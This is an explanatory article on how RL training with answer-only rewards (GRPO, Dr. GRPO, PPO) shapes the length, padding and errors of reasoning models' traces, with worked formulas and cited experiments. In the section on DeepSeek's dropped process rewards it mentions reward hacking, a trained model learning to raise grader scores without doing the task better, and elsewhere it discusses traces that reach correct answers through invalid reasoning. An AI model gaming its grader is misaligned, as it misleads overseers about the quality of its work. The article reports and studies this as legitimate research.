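# Why Reasoning Models Write Long, Padded or Partly Wrong Reasoning

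## How are reasoning models trained, and what does the reward look at?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, with a detailed account of its training. Researchers call the working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and writing it often helps the model answer correctly. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of DeepSeek's account published in the journal Nature, reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write a separate trace, solved 24.7% and wrote about a twelfth as much text.

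Much of that text can be unnecessary, and some of it wrong. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning trace for this problem: if the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b, find a + b. A logarithm needs a positive argument, and x² is positive everywhere except at x = 0, so a and b are both 0 and a + b = 0. The first of the trace's 86 steps restates the problem and works out the domain, and a judge model can give the answer from that step alone. In the other 85 steps, DeepSeek-R1 derives the same result in a dozen ways, checks whether "log" means the natural or base-10 logarithm, tries reading the expression as log_x 2 (the logarithm of 2 to the base x), and returns to 0.

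Nearly all of this is padding. The repeated derivations are correct but add nothing, and the question about the base does not matter because the domain is the same in either base. Reading the expression as log_x 2 is an error, because that is a different function and its domain does not have the form the problem states. The model dropped that reading and answered correctly. Length alone does not prove padding, though. Zhai and colleagues also describe a 45-step trace on a number-base problem where cutting the trace at any earlier point stops the model from reaching the answer.

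Whether training put those 85 steps there, or merely failed to take them out, depends on what the training measures.

### Imitation and reward

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything written so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model writes both the reasoning trace and the answer this way, and a pair of markers shows where the trace starts and stops.

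Training changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text (14.8 trillion tokens of it for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1). Developers then turn this base model into a reasoning model with some mixture of imitation and reward.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. Developers collect questions with the responses they want, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. If the examples derive a result five times, the model learns to do the same. Distillation is fine-tuning on responses written by another model or an earlier version of the same model. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. For the reasoning examples, it kept only responses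 with correct answers and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. A correct trace with many needless checks would still pass this filter if its paragraphs were short.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses to a question instead of copying examples. A program checks the answers, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works only where a program can check the answer. According to the Nature supplement, DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems, as well as programming tasks with test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. The checker compares a number or an option letter with the reference answer, or runs some code, without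 having to evaluate an argument.

### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is still in use, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it to train the specialist models that went into that system.

In each training step, the current model writes several complete responses, or rollouts, to each question. The rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using 32 questions per step, with 16 rollouts for each, to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model trained with reinforcement learning alone. A program then scores every rollout. Leaving format aside, the score is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

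The scores become advantages. With G rollouts and scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Take four rollouts, of which one is correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The correct rollout lies 0.75 above the mean and the others 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or about 0.433. The correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Code that divides by 3 instead of 4 inside the root gives +1.5 and −0.5, with the same effect.) If all four rollouts are right, or all four wrong, no rollout differs from the average, every advantage is zero and the scores push nothing in any direction.

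Last comes the update. Each token in a rollout receives the whole rollout's advantage, so the push on token t of rollout i is roughly

$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t}$$

Here p_{i,t} is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to that token given the question and the earlier tokens of the rollout. Training raises that probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. The details of the loss function affect how much a long rollout counts relative to a short one, and those details alone can change how long the model's rollouts are.

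Suppose the log x² trace had been the one correct rollout of four. The sentence that settles the domain would get +1.73, and so would every repetition of it and the misreading log_x 2. Any correct algebra in the three failed rollouts would get −0.58.

Similar phrases appear in many rollouts, so no single training step determines how likely a phrase becomes. If all four rollouts contain the same needless check, and each copy carries equal weight, the correct rollout contributes a push of +1.73 and the three failed ones contribute −0.58 each, which add up to zero. If only the correct rollout contains the check, its probability rises, whether or not the check helped, and if only a failed rollout contains it, its probability falls. Over thousands of questions, these accidents should tend to average out, and text that correlates with right answers becomes more likely.

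### What the score covers

The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek deliberately did not score the reasoning itself, so a correct answer after a page of nonsense would have earned as much as one after a flawless derivation. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the company's hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores, and says the company wanted to watch the model develop without constraints on content.

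Some of the rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1, the model that DeepSeek built for users, depended on the reasoning trace. One measured the share of words in the target language. A safety model scored the entire response, including the reasoning, while a helpfulness model scored only the final summary. None of these rewards measured whether a step was correct or whether the answer needed it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the training of Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as largely rewarding correct answers. They point out that such training encourages traces that help produce correct answers but does nothing to ensure that the trace is a valid derivation of the answer.

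*DeepSeekMath*, an earlier DeepSeek paper, includes a version of GRPO with process supervision, in which a second model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow. The paper compared the two methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and two benchmarks, and step scores gave better results than answer scores alone. DeepSeek still dropped step scores for DeepSeek-R1, and the Nature supplement lists its reasons under "Unsuccessful Attempts".

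First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because models may not label steps well enough and human labeling does not scale. *DeepSeekMath* had already estimated that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset carefully prepared by trained annotators, were wrong. Third, the model being trained can engage in reward hacking, where it learns to get higher scores from the grader without doing the task better. DeepSeek considers this inevitable once a model grades the steps, and retraining the grader takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

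These arguments are about resources and measurement, and DeepSeek does not claim that bad steps are harmless. It adds that its failures do not rule out using the method to produce good reasoning models, and that step graders ranked finished responses well.

Rewarding only the answer and the format is still common. *Audio-R1* (2026), on reasoning about sound recordings, does this. Other projects also reward the amount or appearance of the reasoning. The format reward in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, to stop the model from skipping straight to the answer. *CLR-voyance* (2026), on clinical decisions, has an optional reward for step markers inside the reasoning block, such as numbered lists, bullet points and transition words. Three markers are enough for the full reward, although the project's standard setup leaves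 this term out. *DeepSeek-V4* applies a different length penalty for each of its three levels of reasoning effort. So the claim that the reward does not depend on the trace is true of the content of the steps in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but it has to be checked for every other model.

### Trained in, byproduct or tolerated

There are three candidate explanations for extra text in a trace, and they predict different things when someone changes the training.

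Text is *trained in* when developers made a choice meant to produce it, or when the model imitates examples that contain it. Retraining without those examples, or without the relevant reward term, should then make the text rare. DeepSeek's two models come close to such a test. Before the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the company fine-tuned the base model on thousands of traces that annotators and a language model had rewritten in a conversational first person. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model without those traces. DeepSeek-R1 tends to write "I", whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero more often writes "we" or avoids the first person. DeepSeek says that the vivid style mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Puduppully and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the experiment with small models trained from scratch on synthetic school mathematics. When the training traces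 contained valid but unnecessary computations, the models' own traces did too.

It is hard to remove imitation completely from a large model's training, because the model also imitates its pretraining text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning and found that its responses already contained "wait", "aha" and proposals to verify the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, so reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing habit more frequent. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a control, it trained an older base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1 and so could not have picked up the habit from o1's imitators. That model scored 22.3% on a 2024 competition,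 against 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. These accuracy scores don't show how repetitive its traces were.

Text is a *byproduct* when a part of the training that developers chose for another purpose makes the model write more of it. Researchers can test for this by changing only the suspected part and keeping the training examples the same. If the text is a byproduct, it should get shorter without a loss of accuracy. The part most often suspected is how the loss function averages over tokens.

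A change to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training shows why accuracy matters in this test. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and performance jumped. The old limit had been limiting the length of responses, but at least some of the added text was probably useful, so the increase can't simply be counted as padding.

Text is *tolerated* when training neither encourages nor penalises it, so it stays. Its frequency should remain roughly level during training, whatever happens to the loss function, and a small penalty should remove it with little or no loss of accuracy. The mixture of Chinese and English in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces is a plausible example. DeepSeek suspects that it came from the two main languages of the pretraining data, and no part of the reward penalised it. When DeepSeek added its score for language consistency,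 the traces became more readable but performance dropped slightly, so it is possible that the mixing helped.

A length penalty is better at showing whether text is useful than where it came from, since it can also shorten text that is trained in or a byproduct. If accuracy falls sharply under the penalty, the text was useful, so the outcome reward would have favoured it. A trace that stays long is harder to interpret, because it may still be mostly padding. In the experiments of *The Halt Vector* (2026), length penalties got rid of the longest traces but did not teach the model to stop earlier in a typical one. The paper's explanation is that the reward is one number for a trace of some 5,000 tokens, which gives very little information about where the model should have stopped.

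Different parts of a trace may have different causes. In the log x² example, the conversational voice could come from the rewritten examples. The repeated derivations could be a byproduct of rewards on harder problems, where a second check sometimes corrects the answer. The misreading as log_x 2 could persist because the reward doesn't penalize an error that the model later corrects. Each explanation needs its own test, and a change that shortens the trace may not remove its errors.

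## Does grading only the answer reward extra text, or merely leave it free?

When a program grades only the final answer, every token of a correct rollout receives the same credit, including any padding. Correct rollouts without padding also receive credit, and making those more likely makes padding rarer. Whether this grading teaches models to pad therefore depends on whether padding changes the chance of a right answer.

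### Equal credit for every token

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the equal credit from the policy gradient theorem, a standard result on how to change a model's parameters to raise its expected reward. A token's credit, or advantage, is the reward that arrives after it minus a baseline. An outcome reward arrives only at the end of the rollout, so the reward still to come is the same for every token. GRPO's baseline, the group's mean score, is also the same for every token, so all tokens get the same advantage.

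Mishra and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports the same failure in actual training, where wrong tokens in correct responses often receive positive advantages and correct tokens in failed responses receive negative ones.

A more exact method would credit each token with the change it makes to the chance of success, and a sentence that changes nothing would get zero. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, estimates these changes with a second model, called a critic. GRPO has no critic, so the credit for a useless sentence can be zero only on average over many rollouts.

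### The expected push on padding

That average is easy to work out for a very simple model. Suppose the model decides once per rollout whether to add a padded passage, and adds it with probability q = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The single parameter θ sets how often the model pads. Let s₁ be the success rate with padding and s₀ the success rate without it. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_0$$

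and since the derivative of q with respect to θ is q(1 − q),

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q)\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

If padding makes no difference to success, s₁ = s₀ and the expected push is zero.

Counting rollouts gives the same result and shows how much credit each kind of rollout gets. Suppose the model pads half the time and is right 60% of the time whether or not it pads. The mean score is 0.6, so a correct rollout scores 0.4 above the mean and a wrong one 0.6 below (dividing by the standard deviation only rescales these numbers). Making a padded rollout more likely raises θ and making an unpadded one more likely lowers it, both with a factor of 0.5.

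| Rollout | Share of rollouts | Advantage | Effect on θ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, correct | 30% | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.06 |
| Padded, wrong | 20% | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.06 |
| Unpadded, correct | 30% | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| Unpadded, wrong | 20% | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.06 |

The argument from equal credit is right that padded correct rollouts push padding up, but the other three groups bring the total push back to zero. If padding raised the success rate from 60% to 65%, the push would be 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 and padding would spread. If padding lowered it to 55%, the push would be −0.0125.

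The balance does not depend on the baseline. Mishra and colleagues show that subtracting the same number from the reward of every option leaves the model's expected update unchanged, because the options' probabilities always add up to 1. The balance does require padded and unpadded rollouts to carry equal weight, and a loss that divides by length weights them differently.

The factor q(1 − q) matters for habits that a model already has when reinforcement learning begins. It is 0.25 when the model pads half the time and about 0.01 when it pads 99% of the time. A nearly universal habit therefore gets a push about 25 times weaker, so padding could survive a long training run even if it is slightly harmful. Rollouts give no push at all when every rollout in their group has the same score, and *EP-GRPO* reports that over half of all tokens belonged to such groups in the middle and late stages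 of training.

Padding can also spread from questions where it helps to questions where it doesn't. Suppose an extra check raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on a tenth of the questions and does nothing on the rest. The average gain is 2 points, so if one parameter governs checking everywhere, training favors checking and the model comes to check on every question. A large model has enough parameters to learn to check only where it helps, but the outcome reward is no higher when it does.

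In real models, the cancelling is visible within single updates. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured how the probability of each token changed in one GRPO step. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own rollout's advantage, and correct and failed rollouts had similar shares of tokens whose probability rose. Their explanation is that updates on identical tokens affect one another, mainly where the model was unsure of the token, so that opposite pushes on shared text cancel. For a given direction in the space of parameters, the push that remains is

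$$S = \sum_i A_i\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

where m_i measures how strongly the gradient of rollout i points in that direction and m̄ is the group's average. The padding formula is a special case, with θ as the only direction.

Cheng and colleagues also tried updating on correct rollouts alone, which mostly raised the probability of template and formatting tokens. When the batch also included failed rollouts, the gains shifted towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions. The simple idea that success reinforces whatever text surrounds it therefore fits a single update on successes fairly well but fits GRPO badly. These measurements cover only single steps, so they don't show how much padding is left after thousands of them.

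### A theorem about endless reasoning

Zhai and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that rewards which ignore length make excessive reasoning optimal. They offer this as the explanation for their finding that, on average, 61% to 93% of the steps in correct traces were redundant.

In the paper's mathematical model, a problem requires K successful steps, and the reasoner chooses among three actions at each point. ADVANCE attempts a step and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts. IDLE writes text that makes no progress, such as a reformulation or a repeated check. STOP ends the trace and gives the answer. The reward is 1 if at least K attempts have succeeded when the trace ends, and 0 otherwise. By Theorem 1, no policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a finite expected length is optimal under this reward.

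The proof takes any policy with a finite expected length and builds a better one. The new policy copies the old one, except that where the old one would stop with fewer than K successes, the new one keeps attempting to advance until it has K, so it always succeeds. According to the proof, the old policy must sometimes fail, because it makes some finite number M of attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M > 0.

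The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample is the policy that attempts to advance until K attempts have succeeded and then stops. It needs K/p attempts on average, a finite number, and always succeeds, so no policy can earn more. The model allows this policy because actions may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the proof uses the same freedom when the new policy continues until it has K successes.

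The error is to treat M as independent of how the attempts turn out. The formula (1 − p)^M would be correct in that case, but a policy that stops at its K-th success can't fail all M attempts and then stop. With K = 1, for instance, it stops after three attempts only if the third succeeded.

A version of the theorem survives for a blind model, meaning one that can't tell which of its attempts succeeded. It has to choose the number of attempts without that information, and one more attempt always improves its chances. (Strictly, no policy at all is optimal in this case, because a model that never stops never answers.)

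Take K = 3 and p = 0.5. A model that can see its successes needs 6 attempts on average and is always right. For the blind model, the result depends on how many attempts it makes:

| Attempts | Chance of at least 3 successes | Gain from the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5 points |
| 6 | 65.6% | 15.6 points |
| 9 | 91.0% | 5.5 points |
| 12 | 98.1% | 1.3 points |
| 13 | 98.9% | 0.8 points |

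After 6 attempts, the blind model still fails a third of the time. It needs 12 to succeed 98% of the time, and without a length penalty, the reward doesn't favor stopping there. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, 12 attempts is the best stopping point, because before the penalty, the twelfth adds 0.013 to the expected reward and the thirteenth adds only 0.008.

Idling still earns no extra reward for either the blind or the sighted model, because an IDLE step never changes the number of successes. The blind model does gain from further attempts at the problem, because it cannot detect whether it already has its three successes. When it does have them, the further attempts are superfluous.

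A real reasoning model falls between the two cases. It can read its own trace, but it has no checker to confirm whether its answer is right. It can also lose progress by abandoning a right answer, which the mathematical model rules out. Suppose the first answer is right 95% of the time, and a check corrects 40% of wrong answers but makes 1% of right ones wrong. The check gains 2 percentage points of accuracy and loses 0.95, so answer-only grading slightly favours it. If the first answer is right 99% of the time, the same check gains 0.4 points and loses 0.99, so answer-only grading disfavours it.

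The size of the push matters too. The blind model's fourth attempt is worth almost 19 points. By the padding formula, it gets a push about fourteen times as strong as the twelfth attempt does, if the model makes each attempt half the time. A theorem about optimal policies leaves out such differences, and training may never get near the optimum.

For the same reason, the theorem has little bearing on distilled models. Zhai and colleagues extend it to these models because the student imitates a teacher whose training did not penalize length. But the teacher's traces are finite, and the student learns to write traces of about the same length, regardless of what length would have been optimal for the teacher.

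### Rewards that ignore length and still shorten the reasoning

If the padding formula is right, a reward with no term for length should shorten reasoning whenever longer traces score worse. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 3 billion parameters, using several rewards. One was the usual kind, which grades the model's answer as right or wrong and gives a little credit for the correct format. Others need no checker because they use the probability, or its logarithm, that the model assigns to a reference answer from the data after its own reasoning. These rewards can therefore be used to train on proofs and other long answers that no program can grade.

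The table gives the average reasoning length in tokens before and after training. The counts include formatting, so a trace with no reasoning still has about 5 tokens.

| Model and data | Before | Right-or-wrong reward | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | – | 470 | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | – | 225 | 5 |
| Llama, general instructions | 134 | – | 59 | 14 |
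| Qwen, general instructions | 84 | – | 17 | 17 |
| Llama, MATH problems | 327 | 321 | 314 | 299 |
| Qwen, MATH problems | 222 | 452 | 429 | 381 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR problems | 355 | 295 | 340 | 437 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR problems | 218 | 454 | 481 | 533 |

On proofs, the log-probability reward nearly eliminated the reasoning. To find out why, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions from the Llama model before training. For a given question, the reference proof tended to be less probable after a longer trace. When they pooled all the questions, the correlation between trace length and the proof's probability was slightly positive but close to zero. But training compares rollouts only with others for the same question, so the negative correlation within questions pushed the model toward shorter reasoning.

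The probability reward did not change the length of the reasoning on proofs. The chance of reproducing a long reference proof word for word is practically zero after any trace, so all rollouts scored about the same. This is the case s₁ = s₀, for which the formula predicts no change in length. On general instructions, the same reward shortened the reasoning, possibly because some of those reference answers are short enough to have a noticeable probability.

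In the column for right-or-wrong grading, which is the most relevant to ordinary reasoning models, Qwen's reasoning doubled in length on both MATH and DeepScaleR. Llama's hardly changed on MATH and shrank by about a sixth on DeepScaleR. Accuracy rose sharply in all four cases (on MATH, from 21% to 56% for Qwen and from 17% to 43% for Llama). Reasoning can therefore get longer or shorter under the same reward, depending on the model and the problems.

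The collapse on proofs happened partly because the log-probability reward also trains the model directly on the reference answer, and both models were initially unused to writing such answers after their own traces. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues taught the Llama model, before this training, to produce reference proofs after traces it had written earlier, its reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens. The model still only matched ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning, though. Penalizing short traces also kept the reasoning long, but made the reference answers less probable.

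More training might change this. On mathematics problems, the log-probability reward shortened the reasoning at first, but the length then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also note that an earlier project trained about ten times as long with a related reward and eventually did better on long answers than fine-tuning alone.

### Successful rollouts that repeat their answers

For right-or-wrong grading, the open question is whether padded rollouts succeed more often. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) found signs that they do in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with rewards for the answer and the format only, as DeepSeek had done for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In each trace, they located the first sentence at which a program could extract the correct answer. During training, words related to checking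 became more frequent both before and after that point. Among rollouts for the same question, successful ones repeated their answer more often than failed ones. Wei and colleagues argue that GRPO then reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning that found the answer, though they add that it may not reinforce every later token.

Studies of total length suggest the opposite. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer ones were less often correct, typically because the model made an early mistake and did not recover. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), picking the shortest trace for each question instead of a random one raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average. These results are compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding, because a model that has made a mistake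 can write a lot before it has any answer to repeat. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) is harder to reconcile with that finding. Among traces for the same question, those with less reviewing were generally more often correct, although the link was weak on science questions.

GRPO doesn't necessarily reinforce repetition, even if successful rollouts repeat themselves more. Suppose half of a model's rollouts find an answer early and are right 90% of the time, while the other half don't and are right 10% of the time. Rollouts with an early answer repeat it half the time, which doesn't change their accuracy, and rollouts without one never repeat. Then 90% of the rollouts with a repetition are right, against 37% of the rest. Yet the expected push on repetition is zero, because the choice between repeating and finishing comes up only in rollouts with an early answer, where both options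 succeed equally often. So s₁ and s₀ have to come from rollouts that have reached the same point. Wei and colleagues compared whole rollouts, which doesn't show the difference between s₁ and s₀.

Checking became more frequent in their training run, possibly because it helped. In one of their examples, a walk takes 3 hours and 24 minutes, and the question asks for the time in minutes. Early in training, the model worked out the hours and minutes correctly but answered 344. Later it converted them properly and answered 204. Later still, it reached 204, wrote "Wait, let's ensure all steps are accurate", then redid the whole calculation and repeated 204. The second pass includes the conversion to minutes, the step that had gone wrong earlier. Telling the needless check after 204 from a useful one after 344 requires the reference answer, so a reward that favours the useful check will tend to produce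 the needless one as well. The loss function is another possible cause, because it divides each rollout's update by its length.

Wei and colleagues then changed the training to remove reasoning that follows the correct answer. Their method, dynamic rollout editing, prompts the model for a final answer at points after the correct answer appears. It looks for the first point where the model gives that answer and closes its reasoning, then deletes the rest of the reasoning and has the model write a new final response. The edited rollout joins the group with a score of 1, while a correct but unedited rollout gets 0 and a wrong one gets −1.

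They applied this to three Qwen3 models that already wrote long traces. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the reasoning shrank on average to between 72% and 78% of its original length, mostly through cuts after the first correct answer. Accuracy rose slightly for two of the models and fell by one point for the largest. In one competition example, the original model wrote about 12,200 characters after reaching the correct answer, and the retrained model wrote 32. For these models, the text after the answer had little net effect on accuracy, so grading only the answer would do little to encourage or discourage it.

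Ordinary GRPO on the same three models fits this. It shortened their reasoning by 4%, 2% and 9%, without the runaway growth that Theorem 1 would suggest. But the runs lasted only 100 steps, and training capped rollouts at 28,000 tokens, which could itself have favoured shorter traces.

Equal credit was also a problem for the editing method. An unedited rollout scores lower than its edited copy, and GRPO would apply that lower score to every token in the unedited rollout, including the useful reasoning that both versions share. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded the shared part from the unedited rollout's loss. Without this exclusion, the reasoning before the answer also shrank, and accuracy later fell.

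## Which details of the loss function lengthen or shorten the reasoning?

An outcome reward gives a whole rollout one advantage, and the loss function then spreads that advantage over the rollout's tokens. In standard GRPO, each token's share depends on how many tokens there are. Without the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{mean}(J_1, \dots, J_G)\big], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

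Here J_i is the contribution of rollout i, |o_i| is the number of tokens in that rollout, and the ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its ratio has moved more than ε from 1 in the intended direction. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so the gradient of each token's log-probability is weighted by A_i/|o_i|. This is a response-level loss, because the token weights 1/|o_i| add up to the same total for every rollout.

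### What the division does

If two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. With two correct answers of the same lengths and an advantage of +1, each token gets +0.01 in the short answer and +0.001 in the long one, so training encourages the short answer's tokens more strongly.

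The totals are equal, but a model decides whether to stop at a single token. Suppose a rollout has already gone wrong by token 100. The model either stops there or writes 900 more tokens, and it fails either way. If it continues with probability c, the expected push on the log-odds of continuing is

$$c(1-c)\,\big(-0.001-(-0.01)\big) = 0.009\,c(1-c)$$

which is positive. Training lowers the probability of whichever option the model took, but it lowers stopping by more. The reward is the same for both options, so an unbiased update would leave c alone. If the model already has the right answer at token 100 and the advantage is +1, the sign flips and training favors stopping.

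The padding formula from the previous section can include these weights. Let w₁ and w₀ be the weights per token of padded and unpadded rollouts, and b the baseline. The push on padding becomes

$$q(1-q)\,\big[w_1(s_1-b) - w_0(s_0-b)\big]$$

When a model decides at the very start whether to pad, and padding doesn't change its chance of success, s₁ and s₀ both equal the baseline and the push is zero for any weights. The four kinds of rollout in the earlier table therefore still balance after the division by length. They no longer balance when the model decides later, at a point where its chance of success differs from the average for the question. *TSBPO* (2026), a paper on training agents that act over several turns, derives the general form of the error. With the division, the baseline b no longer cancels out of the expected update, which leaves a term −b∇E[1/L], where L is the response length,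 that generally isn't zero.

Wei and colleagues observed that successful rollouts repeat their answers. The division is a poor explanation for this repetition because it discourages further text once the model has the right answer.

The bias in failed rollouts could still spread to successful ones if the same parameters control checking in both, but failed rollouts are usually longer, so each of their tokens counts for less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,204 tokens in correct responses and 10,436 in wrong ones on the benchmark MATH500. With lengths rounded to 3,000 and 10,000, a padded passage of 1,000 tokens, and equal numbers of right and wrong rollouts, the correct rollouts push against padding about nine times as strongly as the wrong ones push for it.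 Dividing by length can then lengthen failed reasoning only if the model behaves differently when it is failing, for instance by reacting to signs in its trace that it is stuck.

### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"). Instead of dividing by response length, its code divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. It also no longer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation.

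Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. The standard deviation is about 0.24 in a group of 16 rollouts with one correct and 0.5 in a group with eight correct, so the division roughly doubles the weight of the harder question relative to the evenly split one. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. It also raises the weight of questions that the model almost always gets right.

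One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions from the MATH dataset, using a reward based only on the final answer. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer while the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Response lengths differed in the same way for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had been given extra pretraining on mathematics.

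So at least part of the growth under GRPO was a byproduct. It is less clear how much came from dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also changed how questions were weighted. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same bias contributed to the steady growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, but their experiments used far smaller models. The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO needs another explanation, and an obvious candidate is that longer reasoning helps.

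Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length that GRPO uses in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero), although PPO's published objective doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code. Pretraining text fills a context of fixed length, so averaging over tokens divides by a constant, but in reinforcement learning the same code divides by the response length, which the model can change.

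Practitioners now treat Dr. GRPO as a standard fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction also increases the variance of the gradient. Without dividing by response length, a rollout of 10,000 tokens carries ten times the total weight of one with 1,000, so a few long rollouts can dominate an update.

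### How PPO postpones a penalty

Fatemi and colleagues dispute Liu and colleagues' reasoning because a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger denominator. They are right about the value of the loss, since in GRPO the average of A over a response's tokens is A at any length. But the gradient determines the updates, and the stopping example shows that its effect on an individual token still depends on length.

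In their own analysis of GRPO, they reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They first prove that when the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of the token that ends the response reduces the loss. The same holds for every token that continued the response, so this theorem can't establish that responses get longer overall. Their second theorem, which compares two correct responses, does use the division. It shows that, other things being equal, training reinforces the shorter response more strongly.

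Their analysis of PPO adds a separate mechanism. PPO computes each token's advantage from changes in its critic's estimate of the reward still to come:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

T is the length of the response, V is the critic's estimate, r_t is the reward at token t (zero before the end), and λ sets how far back the credit reaches. A common choice is λ = 0.95. Suppose the estimate barely changes until the end, where the reward differs from it by R. The last token then gets credit R, the one before it 0.95R, the one before that 0.95²R, and so on. For long responses, these add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R, regardless of length. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average loss of about −20R/T.

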